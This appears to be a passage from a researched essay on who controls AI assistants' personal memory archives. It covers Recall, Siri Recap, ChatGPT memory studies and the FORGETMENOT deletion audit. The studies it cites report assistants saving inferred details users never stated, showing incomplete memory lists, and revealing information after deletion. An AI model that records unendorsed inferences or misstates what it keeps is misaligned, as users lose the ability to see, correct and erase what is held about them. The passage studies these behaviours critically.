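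Splitting conversations into single facts, instead of storing each conversation whole, improved MemX's results the most. It doubled the share of questions for which MemX found a right entry among the first five. This step is harder for an owner to control. Sun used a DeepSeek language model to do the splitting, and an owner who did it through a remote service would have to send that service every conversation in full.

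### Recall and the limits of local storage

Microsoft's Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, recognises the text in it, and lets the user search for anything that has been on the screen. The first version, announced in 2024, kept the screenshots on the user's computer but stored them in an unencrypted database. The security researcher Alexander Hagenah published a tool that extracted the database's contents, and Microsoft put Recall on hold that June, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

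Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025 with a new design, described in its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). Recall now stays off unless the user turns it on. It encrypts every screenshot, and the keys work only inside an enclave, a protected region of memory that even an administrator cannot read. A security chip ties the keys to that machine. To search, the user signs in with a face or fingerprint, which grants temporary access, and the enclave releases only the data the search requires.

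Users can exclude particular apps and websites, choose how long to keep screenshots, and delete them by time range, app or website. A filter is meant to leave out passwords, card numbers and national identity numbers. Microsoft mentions no way to correct a screenshot, and it is hard to say what it would mean to correct a picture of what was on the screen at a certain moment.

In 2026, Hagenah found another way to get the screenshots, by attacking the program that displays them, which runs outside the enclave. Once the user has signed in, another program running under the same account can insert its own code into the display program and collect the decrypted screenshots and their text, without administrator's rights. Hagenah did not break the encryption, and he called the enclave "rock solid".

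Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on March 6, and the company closed the case on April 3, replying that the behaviour was within Recall's documented security design. That answer fits the way Windows generally works, since a program can usually do whatever the person running it may do, and malware could take its own screenshots once it was on the machine. But with Recall, an intruder could also collect months of screenshots from before the break-in. Microsoft had said, too, that the new design restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with the user's sign-in, which fairly describes what Hagenah's tool does.

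He also found that a standard account could delete Recall's data without authentication. The owner wants to be the only one who can delete it, because an intruder could do so to remove evidence.

The future of Recall is unsettled. In *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, Huculak (2026) reported in October that Microsoft was testing an app that stores only what the user chooses to save. Microsoft has not announced the app, and there is no evidence that it will replace Recall. According to *Windows 11* (2026), a German news report from November, Microsoft apparently plans to change Recall and then offer it more widely.

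Pantheon would give users more control over what enters the archive, but they would have to remember to save things, and SenseCam's automatic pictures had worked better than deliberate ones. Users might also have less control over where their material goes. The test version can use cloud models, and it includes a connection that could let other companies' AI tools read what the user has saved. Huculak writes that Microsoft has considered encryption and separate permissions for each app but has confirmed neither.

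### Following a conversation through Siri Recap

Apple's Siri Recap summarises the conversations of someone wearing a recent Apple Watch. Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026) reported that it arrived in a test version of the watch's software on November 3, 2026. Apple describes what happens to the audio. Fortuna, who extracts evidence from Apple devices for a living, adds details from the company's privacy paper in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*.

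1. The wearer turns Siri Recap on, either by hand or on a schedule based on time or place. A small model on the watch detects whether people are talking, without transcribing them.
2. If they are, the sound goes into a temporary store inside the Secure Exclave, a compartment of the watch's chip that the operating system, the apps and the wearer cannot read. New sound continually overwrites old.
3. The exclave encrypts the sound and sends it to a matching exclave in the wearer's iPhone, which has to be within reach.
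4. The iPhone's exclave decrypts the sound, transcribes it, and condenses the transcript to less than half its length. The watch and the phone then delete the sound.
5. The iPhone encrypts the condensed text and sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running AI models on servers that are supposed to retain nothing. Some context goes with it, such as calendar entries and a rough location like "home" or "grocery store".
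6. The server decrypts the text and writes a summary, omitting some kinds of sensitive information. It returns the summary in encrypted form and deletes the data.
7. The summary appears in the Siri app on the phone, which can delete it automatically after up to seven days unless the owner saves it. Summaries also pass through iCloud, Apple's online storage, to the owner's other devices. They are end-to-end encrypted, which means that only those devices have the keys. Apple stores data that it cannot read.

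The last step splits custody between Apple, which holds some of the storage, and the owner, who holds the keys. The owner can also read, edit, delete and export the summaries, and deleting one removes it from every synced device.

Nobody, including the owner, can hear the audio or see the transcript. This protects the owner, because there is no recording for a thief or a court to obtain. It also makes the power to correct summaries less useful, because an owner working alone has to rely on the same memory that the summaries were supposed to support. Apple warns that summaries may be incomplete or wrong and recommends confirming important points with the people involved.

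The wearer decides when Siri Recap listens but cannot use it without sending text to Apple's servers. Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026) objects that a server has to decrypt the text to process it, which makes the feature less secure than one that runs entirely on the device. The text is encrypted on its way to the server, but that does not resolve the objection. Owners can at least check what they have sent by turning on Apple's log of requests to Private Cloud Compute, which includes requests from the watch.

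After two weeks of testing, MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded that the privacy safeguards make the feature less useful. The safeguards also mainly protect the wearer, not the other people in the conversation.

### A protocol for preferences

Recall and Siri Recap are each tied to one company's devices. The Human Context Protocol, a proposal from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and its collaborators, would let a person use one store of personal information with many AI services. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) objects that companies now infer people's preferences from their behaviour and keep the results. It argues that people should instead state their preferences in ordinary language and share them with AI systems through a common set of rules.

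According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the store would give an AI model three tools: one that describes how the preferences are organised, one that searches them, and one that updates them. The owner could limit what each service can see and withdraw permission later. A travel assistant might learn that the owner prefers trains without learning anything about the owner's health. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes the wider aim as memory that people share selectively "by role, consent, and purpose", though Solid's permissions do not cover purpose.

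This is still a plan, and the lab aims to build a reference implementation, a working version for other developers to follow. The proposal concerns preferences, which are general facts about a person, so it would not by itself provide a lifelog's records of particular events. A rule limiting what a service may use a preference for is effective only if someone can detect a breach, because a company that has received a preference for one purpose can technically use it for another.

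Companies also have to cooperate. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) make this point in *Protocols and Power* about the Model Context Protocol, an existing standard that connects AI applications to outside data. Such a standard gives access only to what a company's software exposes, and an AI application may not expose its users' conversation history or its memory of them. A person could therefore have an excellent store of preferences while the provider kept the fuller record, which is a form of lock-in.

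The table compares the designs by the seven powers.

| Design | Storage | Keys | Read everything | Correct | Delete | Export | Decide each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memex desk | Owner | None needed | Yes, except the dots | Can only add comments | No method described | Yes, by photographing | Yes |
| Solid pod | Owner or chosen host | Usually whoever runs the server | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not apps' copies | Yes | By app and file, not by purpose |
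| MemX | Owner | No encryption described | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by copying the file | Only if all models run locally |
| Recall since 2025 | Owner's computer | Owner's computer, after sign-in | Yes | No method described | Yes | Only in the European Economic Area | By sign-in, which other software can exploit |
| Siri Recap | Owner's devices and iCloud | Owner's devices | Summaries only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chooses when it listens, but cannot avoid the cloud |
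| Human Context Protocol (proposed) | Depends on who runs the server | Depends on who runs the server | Intended | Intended | Depends on who runs the server | Intended | Intended, if recipients comply |

Most of the designs give owners some way to read and delete their records. The power to decide each use of those records is the hardest to secure, because someone else's software usually uses them.

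### An archive at home and a model elsewhere

Suppose an owner keeps the archive on an encrypted disk at home and holds the only keys. But the model that answers the owner's questions runs on a company's servers. For each question, software at home retrieves extracts from the archive and sends them to the company along with the question.

Say that the archive contains 100,000 extracts, the software sends ten with each request, and the owner makes 40 requests a day, or 14,600 a year. If the software chose the ten at random, any given extract would have a chance of 1 − 10/100,000, or 0.9999, of staying at home during one request. To stay at home all year, it would have to escape selection 14,600 times in a row. The share of the archive that leaves at least once is therefore

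1 − (1 − 10/100,000)^14,600 ≈ 0.77

The company would receive about 77% of the archive within a year, and half of it within six months. If the software sent five extracts per request instead of ten, the company would still receive about 52% in a year, because at ten per request many of the extracts are repeats.

These figures are illustrative, and no useful system selects at random. Real retrieval is concentrated because people ask repeatedly about the same job, the same illness and the same few relatives. Software can reinforce this pattern. MemX ranks entries partly by how recently a search last returned them, and this part of the score halves every 30 days. In Sun's example, two entries match a question equally well and are equally important. The entry last returned yesterday scores 0.656, while the entry last returned 60 days ago scores 0.476, even though searches had returned the older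 one more often in total.

When extracts come mostly from a small part of the archive, less of the archive leaves, but the parts that leave are the ones the owner consults most. If nine of every ten extracts came from the same tenth of the archive, nearly all of that tenth would leave within the year, along with about 15% of the rest. The total would be around 23% of the archive instead of 77%. That 23% would probably reveal more about the owner's present life than a random 77%.

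Retrieval errors add to the leak. Sun asked MemX which cloud region a client required. The stored entries didn't contain the answer, but MemX returned an unrelated entry about where to store data. With a remote model, that entry would have left the house without helping to answer the question. MemX returns nothing when no entry shares a keyword with the question and the best match is weak. In Sun's tests, a stricter threshold stopped all such errors but lowered the share of answerable questions whose first result was right from about 96% to 87%.

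Owners cannot realistically approve each extract. If an assistant handles 40 requests a day and each needs ten extracts, the owner would have to make 400 decisions, which would take more than half an hour at five seconds each. In practice, owners can only set general rules and trust software to apply them.

### What would stop the leak

The most complete remedy is to run the model at home too. The owner then has to trust only the software and the machine, but pays for hardware and gets a weaker model than those in data centres. Even Apple, which designs its own chips, sends the condensed text of conversations to its servers to be summarised.

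A local model also shares the computer with the user's other applications, and would slow them down if it examined every screenshot. FOCAL (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) logs what someone does on a computer without sending anything out. To avoid the slowdown, it first gives the names of the apps and windows to a text model, which selects the screenshots worth examining. Compared with a program that examined every screenshot, FOCAL made 72% fewer calls to the model that reads images, and its summaries captured more of the key information, scoring 0.61 instead of 0.38.

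This suggests that careful selection can reduce the computation needed for local processing and improve the results. Yin and colleagues tested FOCAL on 420 short sessions of about 17 actions each, which they assembled from existing screenshots, so the result may not carry over to a full working day. The comparison also does not show how far a local system falls behind a large remote model.

Another remedy is attestation, in which cloud hardware proves what software it is running. Before a phone sends anything to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, it checks cryptographic evidence of the server's software, and it sends nothing if Apple has not approved that software. The system is designed to keep no data after a request and to give no one, including Apple's staff, special access while the server is running. Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can look for flaws.

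In June 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding tasks would run in Google's data centres, on chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google. As a result, the archive's owner gets a stronger model but has to trust more parties. To guard against a dishonest or compromised supplier, Apple records the machines in a public-style ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed, and for the most sensitive components it relies on checks from at least two independent vendors.

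An owner still depends on Apple's judgement about which software to approve, on the chip makers, and on researchers to examine what Apple publishes. Fortuna treats a company's statement that it has no access as "a claim to verify" and credits Apple with making verification possible.

The owner can also choose a provider that promises to keep no data after processing a request. Companies offer such terms mainly to business customers. This option requires no special hardware and works with the strongest models, but the owner has no technical means of checking that the provider keeps its promise. The owner has to trust the company's staff, logging systems and subcontractors, and hope that no court or government orders the company to start keeping data.

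### The burdens of keeping the archive oneself

A person who keeps their own archive takes over work that a provider would otherwise do. The most obvious risk is losing the data, because disks fail and a disk at home may hold the only copy, while a company normally keeps several. Encryption adds to this risk in Recall, where a chip ties the keys to one computer. If that computer broke down, a copy of the encrypted screenshots on another disk would be useless. Only users who are allowed to export their screenshots and have kept their export code can avoid this problem.

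Backups help, but each one is another copy that the owner has to protect, and has to find when deleting something. Storing an encrypted backup with a company while keeping the keys at home, much as Siri Recap does with iCloud, protects against fire and disk failure without letting the company read the archive. An owner who loses the keys or forgets the password may still lose the archive unless the company can restore the keys, and a company that can do that can also read the archive.

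Disk encryption largely protects an archive if a burglar steals the locked computer, but malware that runs while the owner is signed in can still take a great deal, as Hagenah showed. Few households have anyone who watches for intruders or installs security updates promptly. Privacy Guides similarly argues that even a week of Siri Recap's condensed summaries could reveal a lot to an attacker who gained access to the phone. A provider can afford better defences, but its store is a more attractive target because it holds many people's archives.

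Encryption protects owners least from the people they live with. A partner or parent may know the PIN, share the computer account, or insist that the owner unlock the device. Recall keeps data from separate Windows accounts apart, but this doesn't protect a couple from each other if they share an account. It also accepts a PIN as a fallback so that users can still reach their data if a fingerprint reader or camera breaks, but anyone who has seen the owner type the PIN can use it too.

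Exporting gives other people another way to get at the archive. Microsoft's *Use a screen reader to export Recall snapshots in Windows* describes a continuous export that runs until the user turns it off, with a reminder every 30 days. Microsoft does not let other users or administrators start an export on someone's behalf, but a person who has the owner's PIN and export code can start one as the owner. That person might copy new screenshots for weeks before the owner noticed.

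Moving the archive to a provider would not solve this, because someone who can make the owner unlock a computer can usually also make the owner log in to an account. Keeping fewer records would help more. If Siri Recap deletes its summaries after seven days, a controlling partner can read at most a week of them, but the owner also loses the long record that Bush wanted to be able to consult years later.

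## Who writes the archive, and whether its owner can see and erase it

The third premise is that the archive's contents are the owner's own and that the owner can inspect them. The 1945 memex nearly meets this premise, but an assistant's software chooses which parts of a conversation to keep and how to word them. Two studies of ChatGPT histories have measured how often users ask the assistant to keep something.

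### Who asked for ChatGPT's memories

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had obtained their data this way and donated it to research. The donors came from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Each had actively used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe.

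The donated files record each time ChatGPT wrote to its memory, along with the message the user had just sent. Sixty-five donors had such entries, 2,050 in all. To find out who had started each one, Dash and colleagues searched the user's message for words such as "remember", "save", "note that" and "forget". They found such words in 84 cases, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had started the other 96%.

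A word search is a crude test. It misses requests like "keep in mind that I'm left-handed" and wrongly counts questions about whether ChatGPT remembers a certain film. But even if the search had missed four out of every five requests, ChatGPT would still have started about 80% of the entries.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result from a different population. They studied histories that users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026, which contained 7,051 memory updates from 766 people. They searched for requests using phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted near matches to catch typing errors and unusual spellings. They classed 95.36% of the updates as automatic.

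Neither study shows that users objected. OpenAI discloses that ChatGPT may save useful details without being told to, and the files do not show whether users later read the entries and were happy with them. But ChatGPT did not always prompt users to look. When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature themselves, the notice that ChatGPT had updated its memory sometimes did not appear.

### What the entries said

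Dash and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label all 2,050 entries. It labelled 28% as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data in the law's special categories, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. Health was the most common of these. OpenAI's documentation had said that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information without being asked. The 28% is a rough estimate, because two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand and agreed with the model only 74% of the time on average.

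The model also labeled 52% of the entries as containing psychological content, and the researchers agreed with its labels here about 93% of the time. One entry recorded that a user had been lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user was afraid of failing, especially in career decisions. Most of the psychological entries were less intimate. Nearly three quarters of them described "desires", a broad category that includes ordinary preferences as well as hopes for a different life.

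Health information is harder to count. Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of the memory entries in their collection disclosed something about health, roughly twice the proportion for whole conversations, but their own risk scores cast doubt on that figure. The model that sorted the entries also rated their risk, and it gave 82% of them the lowest rating, which was meant for cases where the user had shared no personal health data. At least 1,600 entries must therefore have been labelled both as health disclosures and as containing no personal health data. Most of the supposed health disclosures were details such as age, gender or occupation. The figure falls to 18% if only entries with a higher risk rating are counted. High-risk items made up 3.6% of both the entries and the conversations, which contradicts Zaman and Hoque's suggestion that memory concentrated the most sensitive material.

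Their examples do show that ChatGPT can record an episode as a general fact. In one, a user asks about symptoms on a particular day, and ChatGPT notes that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". A later reader could not tell from the note that the cough may have cleared up within a week.

Dash and colleagues also examined whether the entries were accurate, and reported that 84% were directly grounded in what users had said. The 84% is actually the average share of an entry's words that also occur somewhere in the user's history, which includes earlier memories. In a long history, many common words will match by chance, and a mistaken memory can appear to support the next one. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that had prompted it, the overlap was 47%.

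In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each of ChatGPT's entries followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated outright or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with nearly all. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that the judge could not see. Others were guesses. When one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is probably true but is not what the person had said.

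### Software that records its own impressions

Developers can rule out such guesses. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, including four assistants and four companions (chatbots meant to act as a friend or partner). The instructions for an assistant called GAIA allow only the user's own statements as evidence about the user, and exclude anything the assistant has said, so that its guesses are not later treated as facts.

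A companion called Miru stores impressions that the model forms from the dialogue, including what upsets the user and how close the two have become. Another file contains an account of the relationship, including the user's reactions when Miru got in touch unprompted, so an ignored greeting can become part of it. Feng and colleagues found no code that shows this account to the user.

Assistants and companions differ only in degree. The companion N.E.K.O saves only conversations in which the user took part and records the user's corrections, while the assistant Sentient stores facts about health and relationships. Feng and colleagues did not run any of the programs, so their findings concern what the software is built to store, not how often it stores something false. Their main point is that a user cannot tell from a friendly, well-informed reply whether the assistant is drawing on the user's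 own words or on its earlier interpretation of them. This is also true of commercial products.

### An audit with invented people

Donated histories show what ChatGPT wrote down, but not whether it kept anything elsewhere. To test this from the outside, an auditor has to know exactly what the assistant could have learned. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people and gave each 83 personal details, from names and incomes to surgery dates and drug use. The details were plausible but rare, so that an assistant could not easily guess them.

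In June and July 2026, they set up free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika. On some accounts, the invented person mentioned the details in ordinary chats, such as when asking for help with an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. On others, the person pasted in a document containing the details and words such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite.

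The researchers then questioned each assistant with everything in place, with the chats deleted but the saved memory kept, and with both deleted. They checked the memory list that the product shows its user, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each detail by name. They also tried indirect methods, such as setting a task that required the detail or claiming to be in a hurry. A detail counted as stored if, with the chats deleted, it appeared at least once in the visible list or in answer to a direct question. The table gives the results for ordinary chats, as percentages of the 83 details.

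| Assistant | Stored | In the visible list | Revealed when asked by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 71% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 48% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 35% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 25% |

ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 details, including all those about finances and painful life events. Claude stored the fewest, but it also kept all the financial details.

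The pasted documents raised the totals for every assistant except Replika. Copilot's rose from 40% to 65% and Claude's from 31% to 47%. Claude kept no names, phone numbers or similar identifiers from ordinary chats, but it kept half of those in the pasted text. The invented person only wanted help with a document, so a stray word in someone else's email can be enough to add an entry to the archive. A word search like the one Dash and colleagues used would have counted these entries as the user's own requests.

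### What the visible list leaves out

Jarin and colleagues summarise the gap between what assistants store and what users can see as "around 20%", a difference in percentage points rather than the share of the archive that users can see. When the researchers asked about each of the 83 details by name, the assistants revealed on average 21 points more of them than their visible lists contained, and 19 points more than they gave in answer to the general question.

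The gap also varied widely between products. Claude's list contained as many details as Claude revealed on request, so its gap was zero. ChatGPT could supply 59 details but listed 33, a gap of 31 points. Copilot and Gemini listed none of the details from ordinary chats, so everything they revealed counts towards the gap. Across the three assistants that listed something, the average gap was about 14 points. Some of the unlisted material may also have come from chats that the researchers had deleted but the provider had not yet purged, rather than from a hidden memory.

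The record that users can see of ChatGPT's newer memory is incomplete, by OpenAI's own account. OpenAI calls the readable summary a "high-level view" that may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that the product does not display individually. A separate panel lists sources that contributed to a reply, but it may not show every factor either. OpenAI suggests that users who want to know more about a topic ask ChatGPT. Those users are in the same position as Jarin and colleagues, who got many more details when they already knew what to ask about.

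Some users had treated the older list of saved memories as something they wrote themselves. In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one of them describes using the list as a "lightweight configuration layer" and says the switch to a summary was very disruptive. Users can go back to the list where OpenAI offers the option.

The change also affects outside scrutiny. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they can tell, the files users export from ChatGPT no longer include memory entries. If so, researchers cannot repeat either donation study on the new system.

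Software-written descriptions of users are starting to move between companies. In March 2026, Google introduced a tool for bringing memories from other assistants into Gemini. Its demonstration showed a summary of someone's stored memories, described in the text as "a durable synthesis." Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, remarks that software, not a person, had assembled the text from months of passing comments. A wrong inference in such a text would reach the second company without the conversations that might correct it.

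### What survives deletion

Jarin and colleagues also deleted everything they could, waited 48 hours, and asked about each detail again. The table shows how often the assistants answered correctly. "Before" means the researchers had deleted the chats but not the saved memory.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats: before | Ordinary chats: after | Pasted text: before | Pasted text: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
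| ChatGPT | 35% | 27% | 46% | 28% |
| Replika | 26% | 13% | 21% | 18% |
| Copilot | 25% | 24% | 33% | 2% |
| Gemini | 10% | 0% | 21% | 8% |
| Claude | 10% | 1% | 19% | 5% |

Deletion worked well for Claude and fairly well for Gemini, although Gemini still revealed a few details in response to indirect questions. For ChatGPT, deletion removed only about a quarter of the correct answers after ordinary chats. The remaining answers included a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, drug use and an estrangement from parents. Lucky guesses cannot explain a rare diagnosis, though they might explain some answers about relationship status, which has few possibilities.

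Oddly, deletion in Copilot made almost no difference after ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after pasted text. One possible explanation is that Copilot had listed many of the pasted details, so the delete button could remove them, but had never listed the details from ordinary chats. Jarin and colleagues did not test this.

The 48-hour wait limits what the audit can prove. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, and when a user turns off recall of past chats, it schedules the derived information for deletion within 30 days. Details that ChatGPT still had after two days might have been gone after five weeks. But a person who deletes a diagnosis before handing the laptop to a relative needs it gone at once, and ChatGPT doesn't show that it is still using the information. The audit also covered only two invented people on free accounts. OpenAI was replacing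 its memory system at the time, so the exact percentages may already be out of date.

Deleting a fact from ChatGPT takes several steps, even without technical faults. Someone who wants it to forget an illness has to delete the saved memory, the chat where the illness first came up, any mention in the summary or in archived chats, and any file that contains it, and disconnect any linked app where it appears. Deleting only the chat can leave the saved memory in place. A button labelled "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but doesn't delete the information.

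Open-source projects also define forgetting differently. Feng and colleagues found that GAIA keeps outdated facts next to the current ones, and that an assistant called Leon marks a record as deleted but erases it only after a waiting period. A memory component called Ombre Brain scores each memory for importance and emotional intensity. It lets memories with low scores fade unless the software recalls them often, then moves the faded ones to an archive. A painful episode could therefore stay in use because it was intense, while a small detail the owner wanted to keep could be archived.

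### Otto's notebook

Bush meant the memex to supplement its owner's memory. Philosophers have since asked when an outside record becomes part of a person's memory. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what Inga's memory does for her, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

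They do not say this of every record. Four features of the notebook support their conclusion:

1. *Constancy.* The notebook is always part of Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. *Access.* He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. *Trust.* When he reads an entry, he accepts it automatically.
4. *Past endorsement.* He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

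Clark and Chalmers considered past endorsement the most debatable of the four, because a person may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They also argued that if a person's mind extends into their surroundings, interfering with those surroundings can sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On this view, a company's rewriting of someone's archive might be closer to altering a memory than to updating a customer file.

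A memex meets these conditions only in part. It is a desk, so it can't help an owner who is out looking for a museum. At the desk, access takes a few taps if the owner can find the name of the trail. Trust and past endorsement vary by item. The owner joined every link in his trail on Turkish bows and wrote some of the pages himself, so he has good reason to accept them later, but he may never have opened most of the encyclopaedia. The trails, rather than the reference works stored with them, are therefore the best candidates for an extension of his memory.

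SenseCam's pictures do worse on constancy and access, because the wearer had to connect the camera to a computer before seeing them. They also lack past endorsement, because the wearer chose to put the camera on but did not choose the pictures. In Mrs B's case, her husband removed the unwanted ones. The missing endorsement matters less than it would in a notebook, because a picture of a café table records light that reached the lens and contains no claim that the lunch was pleasant or that the wearer likes cafés. The wearer draws any such conclusion herself when she looks at the picture.

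Whether a saved memory works like Otto's notebook depends on who consults it. A user who regularly asks ChatGPT for facts such as the name of her father's medication, and accepts the answers, is using the assistant much as Otto uses his notebook, and it can meet the conditions of constancy, access and trust. More often, though, the software retrieves a note and passes it to the model without the user seeing it. The note then gives the model information about the user, whereas Otto's notebook gives him information about the world. Because the note directly affects the model's reply rather than the user's thinking, it is more like a doctor's file on Otto than like his notebook.

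Some saved memories meet the condition of past endorsement and others do not. A user who tells ChatGPT that she is vegetarian has consciously accepted that claim, and the note exists because she made it. On a generous reading, this meets the condition even though she did not ask for a record. By GPT-4o's ratings, roughly three quarters of the entries in Dash and colleagues' collection would pass on that reading. Inferred notes fail the condition. The person who asked for similar bands never affirmed liking Nirvana, and the person who asked about a cough never affirmed that it was persistent. Miru's impressions of its users fail more clearly, because they were never the users' own thoughts.

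### Whether people write their own memories

A defender of inferred notes can reply that people do not deliberately form many of their own memories either. Someone may remember an embarrassing remark for twenty years without ever deciding to. The brain selects details, fills in gaps and draws conclusions without the person's approval, and the resulting memories still belong to that person. If a memory counted only when its owner had approved it, many of Inga's would not count.

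Recent work on memory gives this reply some support. In *The Write Kind of Memory*, Popple (2026) argues that Clark and Chalmers overlook what a brain does with its memories. Biological memory reconstructs the past and regulates its own reliability, and Otto's notebook does neither. A system that merges old notes, updates them and draws conclusions, as ChatGPT's background process does, seems less vulnerable than a notebook to Popple's objection.

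The reply defeats a strict rule that every entry must have its owner's prior approval, but it is less convincing as a defence of ownership because it leaves out how errors get corrected. When Inga misremembers something, the mistake arises from her own attention, feelings and beliefs, and the rest of what she knows can often correct it without any effort. A mistaken note about a user comes from software that a company designs and can change, and the user's other knowledge can't correct it unless she sees the note or notices something strange in the assistant's answers.

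Otto's notebook doesn't correct errors automatically either, and he accepts whatever he reads in it. His past endorsement of each entry matters so much because he can keep out a falsehood only when he is writing. If a stranger wrote the wrong address in the notebook, Otto would walk there. An archive that its owner neither wrote nor read lacks this safeguard, even if the process that produced it closely resembles a brain.

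Owners could still approve a note after the software has written it. This is not much work for the older saved memories. Donors in Dash and colleagues' study who had any entries averaged about 32 each, and at five seconds per entry they could have reviewed them all in under three minutes. Zaman and Hoque propose asking when the note is saved, through a short chat message that shows what the assistant has saved, with options to undo or edit it.

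Dash and colleagues built a tool that warns users, before they send a message, what an assistant might infer from it and suggests a less revealing version. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about ways to quit. In a test with 36 messages, the researchers judged that about nine in ten of the rewritten versions still produced a useful answer. The tool does not help people who want the assistant to know about them, because it removes personal details.

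It is harder for users to approve the kind of memory that ChatGPT now uses by default. A background process keeps revising the information stored about them, so a user who approves the summary in June has not approved the July version. Users also cannot approve stored details that the summary omits.

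## What changes when a company holds the archive

Suppose someone keeps an archive on a disk at home, containing two years of conversations with an assistant, the notes that software has drawn from them, and the emails and photographs that the assistant can consult. The owner then moves all of it, unchanged, to the company that runs the assistant. According to the fourth premise of the case for the memex, either an assistant can work well without this move, or the move makes little difference to the owner's privacy.

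The first alternative already looks doubtful for anyone who wants the strongest models, because keeping the archive at home but using a model that runs elsewhere exposes the parts the owner uses most. The second depends on what the company is allowed to do with the archive, whether the owner can take it back, and who else can get access to it.

### What the company may do with it

Only the owner can use what is in a memex, whereas a provider that holds a user's archive can also use it for purposes set out in its privacy policy. The May 18 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) covers everything a user types or uploads, as well as data from connected services. OpenAI may use this material to answer the user, personalise its products, develop new ones and train its models. It also monitors submissions for misuse. Users can opt out of training and turn memory off.

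Training is harder to undo than storage. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that a saved memory usually sits in something like a conventional customer database, where a company can find and delete it. What a model learns in training is spread across billions of numbers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that Anthropic will not use a deleted chat to train future models, but that the chat remains part of any model already trained on it.

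People may also read the archive. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Reviewers, including outside contractors, read some of the chats to judge Gemini's answers. Google separates these chats from users' accounts before contractors see them, although a chat's contents can still identify its author. Users who don't want Google to train on their future chats can turn off the Keep Activity setting, but Gemini then loses its connection to Gmail and other Workspace apps. Someone who wants an archive as full as the memex therefore has to let Google train on their conversations.

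Advertising is the newest use of the archive. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The software matches ads to the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, can also use past chats and memories, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health or politics and says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Users can switch personalisation off, and those on the free plan can remove ads altogether if they accept fewer messages and tools.

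The table compares the main terms for personal accounts in 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Unless the user opts out | While Keep Activity is on | If the user allows it |
| Advertising | Free and Go plans, in some countries | Chats not used for ads | No ads |
| After the user deletes a chat | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Chats that reviewers have read stay for up to three years | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions |
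| Other periods | Longer for legal, security or fraud reasons | Automatic deletion after 18 months, unless the user changes it | Up to five years, de-identified, if the user allows training; two years for chats flagged as violations, and seven for their safety scores |

These periods are what the companies promise. Jarin and colleagues' audit found details that some assistants could still produce two days after deletion.

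The companies can also change the terms after the archive has built up. People who let ChatGPT save memories in 2024 did so almost two years before it carried ads. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until October 8 of that year to decide whether Anthropic could train Claude on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Google promises to tell users clearly if it starts using Gemini chats for ads. Anthropic says it is committed to not selling users' data and to keeping Claude free of ads. Someone who keeps the archive at home doesn't have to follow such announcements, because no company has the data to put to a new use.

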